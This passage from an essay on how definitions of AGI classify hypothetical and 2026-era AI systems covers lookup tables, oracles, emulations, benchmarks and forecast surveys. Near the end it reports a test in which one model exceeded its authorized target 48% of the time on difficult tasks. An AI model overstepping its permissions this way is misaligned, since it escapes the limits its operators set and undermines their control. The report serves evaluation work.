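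Some coordination is also necessary to divide the financial report into steps and combine the results. It doesn't have to be central, since agents that negotiate directly could produce the same report as agents with a manager.

Common ownership is the weakest of the four. If a company sold its robotics division, the software could work exactly as before. Systems with different owners can also contribute to one result. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), a blog post about OpenAI's announcement, describes how the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge made extensive use of both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex in their work on related problems, although in that case the two mathematicians connected the systems.

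Shared goals are another possible criterion. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that creates 17 copies of itself to improve a home's internet connection, and ask whether the law should treat them as one agent or eighteen. They answer with an example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, punishing one achieves nothing, and the law has to treat them as one.

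Counting programs as one system when they share goals works well for deterrence and for definitions of AGI that require a goal-directed agent. It works less well for measuring ability, because programs with opposing goals may do excellent work together, as when one writes proposals and a rival tries to discredit them. Also, two copies with identical goals can't combine their skills if they never communicate.

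The table applies the original four criteria to several cases:

| Candidate | Common interface | Shared memory | Coordination | Common owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with harness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Two copies with different customers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents | For staff | Within groups, partly between them | Yes, with human help | Yes |
| An open market of AI services | No | No | Through prices and contracts | No |
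| A human company | Usually | Partly | Yes | Yes |

A practical test for ability would focus on memory and coordination. Testers would fix the system's boundary in advance, then set tasks that require several of its parts, with later tasks depending on earlier ones. Nobody outside the boundary would be allowed to choose which part to use or carry information between parts. A collection of parts that still succeeded would count as one system, whatever its internal design. A company's separate products would fail if a customer had to copy results from one into another.

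### Whether a human company would pass

A good construction firm would pass this test. A client can ask for a school, and the architects, engineers and accountants will share drawings and costs with each other without the client's help. The law also treats a company as one actor. Arbel and colleagues note that it remains the same company even if every shareholder, manager and employee changes. An AI system could similarly stay the same while its developer replaces the model inside it, as OpenAI did during the Navier–Stokes work.

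Philosophers disagree about whether a company is an agent in its own right. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reviews the debate. Peter French argued in 1979 that an organizational chart and a set of decision rules can turn individuals' intentions into a decision of the company. Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it has states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. Manuel Velasquez replied that a company's actions always originate in its members, and that the company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense.

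Velasquez's objection matters for a definition of AGI that requires a system to have its own intentions. It matters little for one based on task coverage, because the firm builds the school whether or not it has intentions beyond those of its staff.

A company can do far more kinds of work than any of its employees. If a company can be one system, so can a large team of AI agents, and the team might outperform every individual human while still doing worse than a human company with the same budget. A definition that counts such a team as one system therefore has to specify whether "human level" means the level of one person or of an organization.

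## How each definition classifies hypothetical systems

Real AI systems combine so many features that it is hard to tell which of them a definition depends on. Philosophers and AI researchers have therefore imagined systems that have one feature and lack others. The table below judges eight such systems by a strict version of each criterion:

- **Task coverage:** the system can do at least 90% of human cognitive tasks at human level now.
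- **Faculty coverage:** it reaches human level on every faculty, such as memory and reasoning.
- **Learning ability:** it can acquire any skill a human can, with about as much practice, and keep it.
- **Agency:** it works for long stretches without direction and chooses actions for their expected effect on the world.

| System | Task coverage | Faculty coverage | Learning ability | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
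| Giant lookup table | Pass, up to its time limit | Pass, up to its time limit | Depends on whether built-in answers count | Depends on whether behavior is enough |
| Untrained learner | Fail | Fail | Pass | Left open by the description |
| Expert who can't form new memories | Pass on short tasks | Fail | Fail | Pass on short projects |
| Oracle that only answers questions | Depends on whether tasks include acting | Pass | Depends on whether learning includes exploring | Fail |
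| Ten thousand fixed programs | Pass on today's tasks | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The same programs with a development service | Pass, after a delay | Depends on the delay | Depends on how much practice is allowed | Fail |
| General goal-directed agent | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Emulation of a typical person's brain | Depends on the reference human | Depends on the threshold | Pass | Pass |

### A table of every conversation

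In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. This idea refines the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had suggested in 1956 that a huge table of answers could pass such a test, and Block worked out how it could do so.

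Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side makes only sensible remarks. The list is finite because people can type only a limited amount in an hour. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might write what one person would say, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After each further sentence from the judge, it repeats the process with conversations that begin with everything typed so far, until the hour ends.

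Block's hypothetical machine always responds sensibly, but he thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun in advance. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

The table passes any test of a task that people can do by typing for an hour. This includes jobs nobody has invented yet, because the table has an entry for every job description a judge could type. It also passes short tests of mental faculties. If a grader types a list of digits and asks for it in reverse, the table already contains the right answer. A one-hour table can't pass a test of memory after a week, but a table that covers a longer conversation could.

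Whether the machine can learn is harder to determine. Suppose a judge spends the first ten minutes teaching it a new card game and then plays against it. The machine plays well because its stored sensible conversations include some in which Aunt Bertha learns the game. A tester who compared its play before and after the lesson would conclude that it had learned. Built-in answers get full credit under Legg and Hutter's formula but none under Chollet's.

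The same applies to agency. Block argues that an intelligent being could have senses that register only a limited number of inputs, such as eyes that see pictures made of black and white dots. Programmers could then, in principle, list every possible sequence of inputs and a good response to each. A robot that looked up its responses in this list would get around obstacles as resourcefully as a person, without predicting the effects of its actions.

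### Replies to Block

The most obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That allows (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block describes a more compact version that stores only one reply to each remark, but it still needs about 10^750 entries if the judge types half the sentences.

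Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that programmers could shrink the table by using Basic English, which has 850 words, or by imitating a typical person, who gets bored and rambles. He admits that these methods only postpone the explosion in the table's size.

His reply is effective against a claim about the meaning of "intelligence", but much less so against a definition of AGI, which people need for classifying machines that could be built. No one can build the table, so a real machine that handles an hour of unexpected questions must be doing something more efficient than looking up complete conversations. Good behavior in a long, unpredictable test is therefore strong evidence of something more than memorized answers. A short, predictable test provides much weaker evidence, because a modest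 table with a few tricks could pass it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that the definition should count sensible responses only if the system avoids exponential growth in search. Block answers that this concedes his main point, because it sets a condition on how the system works inside. He also finds the condition ambiguous, since a version of his table might qualify if a system only has to postpone the growth for long enough, while humans might not qualify if it has to avoid the growth altogether. A definition of AGI could avoid this dilemma by capping the system's storage, a limit that a tester can check without understanding anything else about the system.

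Another objection is that every computer program owes its intelligence to its programmers. Block disagrees because programmers can give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and it can then find answers that none of them thought of. He compares his table with a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant but are no evidence of his ability. Unlike Jones, though, the table would pass a test that forbids outside help, because its programmers finished their work before the test began.

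### The learner and the forgetful expert

The untrained learner can master any human task in the time a human would need, but it hasn't learned anything yet. It can't read at first, so it fails on tasks and on most faculties. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, it would score zero in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, so its total could be at most 70%.

The ability to learn any task is also different from the ability to learn all of them. Suppose there are 10,000 skilled tasks and each takes a year to learn. A single learner would need 10,000 years to learn them all. If the learner were software, 10,000 copies could each learn a different task in one year, and if the copies could then merge what they had learned, they would form one system with every skill. A definition based on learning has to specify whether copying and merging are allowed, since people can do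 neither.

The forgetful expert comes from Drexler's example of a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories. One scientist wouldn't cover law and medicine too, so the version in the table has expert skill in every field. It can do any task that fits into a day. It can also manage longer projects if its notebook counts as part of the system and the notes contain everything it needs. It fails on memory and lasting learning.

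A definition based on present competence classifies the expert as AGI but not the learner, and one based on learning ability does the reverse. Someone with work to finish this week needs the expert, but the learner matters more for predicting the next twenty years, because its owners can produce experts by training a copy in every field and then freezing it.

The expert may be able to produce a learner too, because its fields include AI research, the one skill that can make up for an inability to learn. Drexler points out that developing a capability means building a system that has it, and that this "need not modify the system that performs the implementation". The expert could therefore work from its notes for a few months and build a machine that learns, even though it would forget having done so.

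### Ten thousand programs, with and without a development service

Suppose that people do 10,000 cognitive tasks today and that a company has a narrow program for each of them, all behind one menu. The set passes a test based on today's list. If new tasks replace 5% of the list each year and nobody changes the software, the set covers 95% of the updated list after one year, about 90.3% after two and 85.7% after three. With a threshold of 90%, it stops being an AGI during the third year.

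A second set has the same programs plus a development service that needs a month to build a program for each new task. About 42 new tasks appear each month, so this set's coverage stays near 99.6% indefinitely. On the day of release, both sets would get the same score on the current task list. Testers can distinguish them only by including tasks that didn't exist when the developers finished.

The fixed set fails because it has programs only for tasks that someone has identified, not merely because it is fixed. Block's table is also fixed, but it has an answer to every request anyone could type. The set resembles the forgetful expert, except that the expert can also work out an unfamiliar problem in an afternoon.

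The development service by itself resembles the untrained learner. If the company deleted all 10,000 programs, the service could rebuild them in a month if it built them all at once, or in about 833 years if it built them one at a time. It provides nearly all of the system's generality because, unlike the other programs, it has to understand any request and find a way to meet it.

Whether the extended set meets a learning requirement depends on how much practice it is allowed. A development service might need 2,000 transcribed pages to build a program that reads old ships' logs, while a new clerk could start after a few dozen. A definition that only requires the skill to appear eventually would count the service as having learned, but the ARC Prize Foundation's definition would not, because it requires humanlike efficiency. The time needed to build a new program causes a similar problem with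 faculties. People can infer an unstated card-sorting rule within minutes, so a system that takes a month to build a card-sorting program doesn't reach human level at reasoning on the spot.

Neither set has agency as a whole, because each program stops when its job is done and no overall goal connects them. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler said he preferred "comprehensive AI services" to "AGI" because people used "AGI" to mean an agent.

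### Where oracles and tools came from

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Oracle AI*. In a 2005 mailing-list post, *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom argued that it seems easier to specify the goal of answering questions under simple constraints than that of remaking the world as humanity would want. His example was to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and to print it on ten pages.

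Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists the oracle as one of four types of advanced AI, which Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarizes. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own to pursue goals that may be long-term. A tool is a system that its designers didn't intend to pursue goals. Tools had become a subject of debate in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky proposed that AGI should work like Google Maps.

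The four types overlap. Bostrom allows that an oracle could be either a tool or an agent that can act only by answering. Arbital's *Oracle*, an encyclopedia entry, treats oracles as a kind of genie. Grace suggests that two separate scales lie behind the types: how goal-directed a system is and how much say people have in what it does. In Grace's example, a system low on both keeps reading scientific papers and turning them into readable books, without trying to bring about any particular result.

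Another version of the Alignment Forum's entry claims that a system that only answers questions and has no goals is "by definition not an AI at all". That wording alone would exclude a machine that could explain any proof and diagnose any illness. Ngo's objection to defining AGI as a utility maximizer also applies here, because whether such a machine needs goals is a question for research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) gives a better argument. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks an oracle needs goals to decide what information to gather and which of countless possible lines of reasoning to follow. People overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who is asked the time and replies "7:30" isn't aware of pursuing a goal, but they wanted to answer and knew to look at their watch. His argument is a good reason to expect an oracle to direct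 its own thinking. It doesn't show that the oracle chooses its answers for their effect on the world, which is what the agency criterion requires.

### The oracle and the agent

The phrase "never acts" has to mean that the system's only intended output is an answer to a question, because no physical system can have zero effect on its surroundings. Yudkowsky points out that even a computer's spinning hard drive slightly moves objects outside the room through gravity.

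Answers can also have large effects through the people who read them. Michael Wilson, to whom Bostrom was replying in the 2005 post, objected that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan lets the oracle use them to change the world. If a candidate follows an oracle's instructions throughout an election campaign, the result could be the same as if an agent had run it, although the candidate can refuse a step.

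This makes the oracle's task coverage unclear. Suppose that 70 of 100 cognitive tasks end with an answer or a document, such as drafting a contract, and the other 30 require action, such as selling a house online. The oracle can do 70 tasks on its own, and all 100 with a clerk who asks "What should I do next?" and does exactly what it says. The clerk contributes no expertise, but if the test forbids outside help, the oracle would score 70% and miss a 90% threshold.

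The same choice affects learning. An oracle can learn a game's rules from a description in the question, but it can't discover them by pressing keys to see what happens, as players of ARC-AGI-3 have to, unless someone presses the keys for it. The oracle meets requirements for cognitive faculties more easily. If it can answer every question, it can answer "What did I ask you last Tuesday?", so it must have a lasting memory.

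An agent and an oracle could use the same trained model and start with the same knowledge. The agent carries out the best action it finds, while the oracle only displays it. According to Grace, Bostrom thinks that each of his types could more or less imitate the others, and that people who can build a good oracle can probably build a generally capable AI. A user might ask the oracle to write the code for an agent. After a year, though, the agent might know more than the oracle, because it could run its own experiments while the oracle had to rely on what people told it.

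If a few lines of software can turn an oracle into an agent, a definition that requires agency is a poor way to judge how far the technology has advanced, though it is much more useful for predicting what a system might do without instructions.

The general agent meets all four criteria, and it doesn't need global ambitions to do so. Grace notes that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign, as would a human if humans were artificial. Because the general agent fits every definition, it can't show how they differ. People who picture only this kind of AI may use the term AGI for years without noticing that they mean different things by it.

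### An emulated brain

An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to respond as that person would. It has the person's goals, so it meets the agency definition. It meets the learning definition only if it also simulates the changes by which a brain forms lasting memories. Without those changes, it would be like the forgetful expert, but with the abilities of the person it copied.

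Block doubts that a computer simulating someone's neurons would be intelligent, although he admits that his argument is incomplete. He imagines a robot copy of you that contains a tiny person who reads only Chinese and has a manual describing your psychology. When someone asks the robot to name its favorite philosopher, the tiny person works out which sound you would make, without understanding the question or the answer, and the robot says "Heraclitus". Block warns that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate, and suggests in a footnote that what matters is whether the system's states cause one another in the way our mental states do. A neuron-by-neuron emulation has a much better claim to meet this condition than a lookup table does. The four criteria concern what the emulation can do, so applying them doesn't require settling whether it is intelligent in Block's sense.

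An emulation's speed could matter more. Drexler considers a machine that performs a quadrillion calculations per second, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, and compares it with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimates of the computing power an emulation would need. If the emulation had to simulate the firing of individual neurons, the machine would have a thousandth of the necessary power, so an hour's thought would take about six weeks. If it also had to simulate the electrical processes within neurons, an hour's thought would take more than a thousand years. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, an emulation that slow would get none of the ten points for speed, even if it got everything else right.

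A fast emulation of a typical person could still fail on some tasks and faculties, as most people would. It would be too narrow for "Competent AGI" on Morris and colleagues' scale and probably below the median on at least one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties. It probably wouldn't get full marks from Hendrycks and colleagues either, because their standard is a well-educated adult. But its abilities would be as general as a human's, so a definition that excludes the emulation requires more than human generality, even if it calls its standard "human-level".

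## How each definition classifies the AI systems of 2026

Some definitions of AGI are so strict that even an emulation of a typical person would not qualify. Others are loose enough that, according to their supporters, language models met them in 2023. When GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, this difference led to a public dispute over whether it was AGI.

### The claims of September 2026

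*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with that phrase on September 3, the day of Astra's release. His other remarks were less definite. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him as calling it "not unreasonable" to feel that the era had begun. In an interview that the AGI Society quotes, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Within days Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The society points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

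OpenAI's leaders disagreed about AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term". Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article whose title asks why people still won't call so strong a model AGI, found three different answers among the company's executives: AGI by the end of the year, 80% of the way there, and already here as a kind of spiritual idea. The article argues that such disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, because a real arrival would end the argument. That doesn't follow, because people who accept all of Astra's test scores can still disagree about which scores matter.

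Huang was more specific in 2024, when, according to another Huxiu article, he said AI might reach AGI within five years if AGI meant passing almost every exam that people have designed. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that September's announcement was his second of 2026. Nvidia's income depends on demand for AI chips, which is a good reason to check his claim but doesn't make it false.

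Investors did not react as if they expected explosive growth. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, explains that economists would expect such growth to raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, so there is less money to lend and borrowers have to pay higher interest. Interest rates are useful evidence of what investors expect AI to do to the economy, but weak evidence of Astra's abilities, because a system could match people at most tasks and still be too expensive, or too tightly regulated, to transform growth.

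Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He is probably right, but such a failure would refute only a claim that Astra can do everything people can. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, sees no definition of AGI stable enough to judge such claims against, and describes AGI as having "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". Her objection is strong against a bare announcement that AGI is here but weaker against a claim that names its definition, since several definitions are precise enough to determine whether a system qualifies.

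### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, compared the model with tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. They include:

- **The imitation game**, better known as the Turing test.
- **The Lovelace Test**, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from its design.
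- **The Coffee Test**, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home.
- **The Robot Student Test**, in which a machine takes university courses alongside people and earns a degree.
- **The Employment Test**, which asks how many of the jobs that people do for pay a machine can do.

The society relies on results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. The evidence on the imitation game is good. Erika Johnson of the University of California reports a 2025 experiment at the university's San Diego campus in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real humans. Astra has no direct results on several other proposed tests.

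The tests on the society's list measure very different abilities, which helps to explain why no test of AGI is generally accepted. A system that excels at mathematics but has no body would fail the Coffee Test, and a chatbot could win the imitation game without being able to do a job. The Employment Test comes closest to the definition in OpenAI's charter, but showing that a system passes it would require far more evidence than OpenAI published with Astra.

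### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The society's list also includes ten tasks from a bet made in December 2024 between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agree that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They set three levels of difficulty:

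| Human standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer probing questions about a new novel; write accurate, engaging short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
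| The most proficient humans | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a Nobel-caliber discovery; convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check |

Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to each task with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges will decide, and it can count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

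Only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a system that passes eight must do at least two that only the most proficient people can do. Hardly anyone could pass. A reader commenting on the original post similarly argued that prizewinning books, films and discoveries would show much more than AGI. Passing would therefore be strong evidence of generality, but failing would be weak evidence against it.

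On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026) called the model impressive and added that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He expected Astra to do best where software can check the answers and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended work.

That count looks too low for at least one task, and perhaps two. Astra can learn unfamiliar puzzle games as efficiently as people, although commercial video games are longer and often require quick reactions. It also converted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean. The bet's clarified rule for proofs requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, so one success doesn't meet it, but it makes the task look well within reach. The proof itself might be a candidate for the task on discoveries. The judges would have to decide whether a mathematical result counts as "Nobel-caliber"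 science, and whether OpenAI's staff, who redirected the agents as they worked, were too involved.

### The case that AGI was already here

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig predicted in 2023 that people would look back on that year's models, despite their flaws, as the first real examples of AGI. In September 2026, Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He calls language an "AGI-complete" task because mastering it makes so many other tasks possible. Language doesn't work this way in people, since someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak and still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in language models.

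In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) compared Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim with Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that a summer's work could solve computer vision. The comparison is a fair warning about forecasts, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing systems that anyone could use at the time. Morris and colleagues therefore gave the better reply, that those systems were too unreliable for their breadth to count.

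*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, Nature, February 2026) makes a more demanding argument, that language models have general intelligence by the standards people apply to one another. Erika Johnson explains that the argument first rules out four requirements. A generally intelligent system doesn't have to be perfect, master every task, think as humans do or surpass them. No person is perfect or masters every task, so it would be unfair to demand either from a machine.

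Chen and colleagues then set out three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and an adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They conclude that models had reached the first two levels, and that anyone who credits individual people with general intelligence should credit the models too. In reply to objections, they compare models' hallucinations to people's false memories, and they answer the point that models have no body by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

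The conclusion is sound if the definition requires only broad competence at the level of one person. It is less secure for the other qualities people associate with a capable person. For example, we can't assume that a model with frozen weights will remember this week's lessons next month, as we can with a human student who wins an olympiad medal.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters because AGI has acquired its own definitions, including one that requires a system to outperform humans at most paid work. A system can be generally intelligent in the way a typical person is and still fall far short of that.

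In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue more broadly that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that later writers weakened this meaning by counting benchmark scores or economic output. Their history is oversimplified, because Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about doing industrial and military work in place of people. Their objection to benchmarks is stronger, because developers can train a model on material that closely resembles a test, and the model may then do worse when conditions change slightly.

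They also argue that similar answers can come from different processes. In one example, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, the people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings. This difference matters to anyone relying on the ratings. But they found it by giving people and models the same cases and recording how confident each was, so it doesn't show that testers have to look inside the machine.

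Some of the shortcomings listed by Quattrociocchi and colleagues quickly became outdated. They wrote that models struggled with long projects and that the models' proofs mostly recombined existing techniques, but OpenAI's agents have since solved Navier–Stokes. Their criticism that people still choose the tasks and correct the results remains largely true.

Two other critics object to judging intelligence by behavior. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the known mechanism by which models generate text is enough to explain what they do, so we need not infer understanding. To establish AGI, Vannacci would want behavior that this mechanism can't fully explain, but no computer program could meet that condition, since its mechanism produces everything it does. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the Nature argument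 to functionalism, a theory that identifies mental states by what they do. This dispute about minds is serious, but most definitions of AGI depend only on what a system can accomplish.

### Verdicts on the current models

The strongest public models in late 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks them in that order on a combined index of tests. The table treats each model together with its company's own harness as one system. The models are similar enough that each definition classifies all three the same way.

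| Definition | Verdict | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Broad competence at the level of one person (Chen and colleagues) | Pass | Already sufficient |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Untested | Rankings against skilled adults on a broad sample of cognitive tasks |
| Better than humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Untested | Results for workers and AI on a representative sample of paid work |
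| Human level at every cognitive task | Almost certainly fail | One confirmed failure is enough |
| Full marks on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Almost certainly fail | A new score, especially for long-term memory |
| Profile of ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Untested | Results for the models and a large sample of people on private tests |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as humans (ARC Prize) | Pass in short games, otherwise untested | Progress over months in an unfamiliar job |
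| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Undecided | The judges' ruling |
| Expert at nearly everything without help (Aguirre's "full" AGI) | Almost certainly fail | Expert results on long projects with no supervision |

The models are strong in some cognitive faculties and weak in others, most clearly lasting memory. They learn as well as people within a short task, but nobody has shown that they improve over six months as a new employee would.

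### Tests of work

The claim that current models can do most human work is harder to judge, because their scores vary so much between tests. The AGI Society lists these results for GPT-6 Astra, the September model:

| Test | What it involves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Multistep professional work | 59.3% |
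| AutomationBench | Office processes | 41.4% |

The unevenness fits Marcus's expectation that Astra would do best where software can check the answers. But these percentages measure the share of each test that Astra completed, and a definition of AGI needs a comparison with people. Very few mathematicians would get close to 97.6% on FrontierMath. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench is above human level if a typical office worker would score 35%, but far below it if the worker would score 90%.

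GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is somewhat better at professional work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), it gained 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the older model's cost. The gain would put it at 64.5%. That is 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, at 5% of Fable's cost, although Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model took over.

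Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra in his own work, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He meant this as a reason not to call it AGI. But Goertzel has done AI research for decades, and a machine that did everything he does, only faster, would be well above the median adult. Creativity is a separate objection, and it counts against Astra only if most people have the spark he finds missing.

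The most useful evidence for the definition in OpenAI's charter would be a comparison of AI with workers across many occupations. OpenAI has such a test, GDPval, which uses professional tasks from a range of jobs. EconoTimes, in an October 2026 article on Astra's test scores, notes that OpenAI published no GDPval result for the model, which leaves open whether Astra meets the company's own definition. Even a high score would need support from results on longer and messier assignments, such as complete freelance projects that clients would pay for, because a test of self-contained tasks doesn't show whether a system can find out what a client wants.

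Employment figures are a poor substitute for the performance comparison in the charter's definition. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to add staff. It also reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. Both findings depend on many things besides AI's performance, including what employers do with the time it saves.

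If the charter's "economically valuable work" includes physical jobs, current systems are much further from meeting its definition. Language models have become good at planning physical work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75 on an early version of a robotics test by Artificial Analysis. But a model that can plan a roof repair still needs a capable robot to carry it out.

### Long tasks and agency

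Current agents choose actions for their expected effect on an assigned task, so they meet a modest definition of goal-directedness. How long they can work without help depends on how reliable they have to be.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a system can complete with a given reliability. Huxiu gives GPT-6 a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability, but only 70 minutes at 80%. METR, which developed the measure, fits an S-shaped curve to the relation between success and the logarithm of task length. A curve of that kind through the two figures gives these rates:

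| Length of task for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The last row extends the curve beyond the two figures, so it is only a rough guide. Real assignments also tend to have vaguer goals than test tasks, so an agent may do worse at work than these rates suggest.

Success at tasks of this length doesn't show that an agent can run something for months. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI managed alone. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests with little scrutiny, and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months. The shop opened well before September, so this result applies to a system older than Astra. Repeating the experiment with the November models would be more informative than another benchmark of tasks that take an afternoon.

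An agent that stays within its instructions can still be goal-directed, just as a contractor who refuses to steal tools still intends to finish the job. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This makes Astra easier to trust with a long assignment, but it doesn't make Astra less of an agent.

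## What the choice of definition does to forecasts and contracts

The definition of AGI that a forecaster chooses can move the predicted date by decades. The best evidence comes from surveys in which AI researchers answered two nearly equivalent questions and gave very different dates.

### Every task or every occupation

In the fall of 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe two questions about machines that outperform people at everything:

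- **High-level machine intelligence:** when will machines be able to do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers?
- **Full automation of labor:** when will machines be able to do every occupation, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers?

The question about tasks was answered by 1,714 people and the one about occupations by 774. The instructions for both were to ignore advantages people have simply by being human, such as eligibility for jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

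Earlier rounds of the survey had a similar gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports on the first round, in which 352 researchers together forecast a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated within 122 years.

| Round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

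These dates are in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people can also do every occupation better. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The 69-year gap is also large. By comparison, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to master every task only 11 years earlier than the others did.

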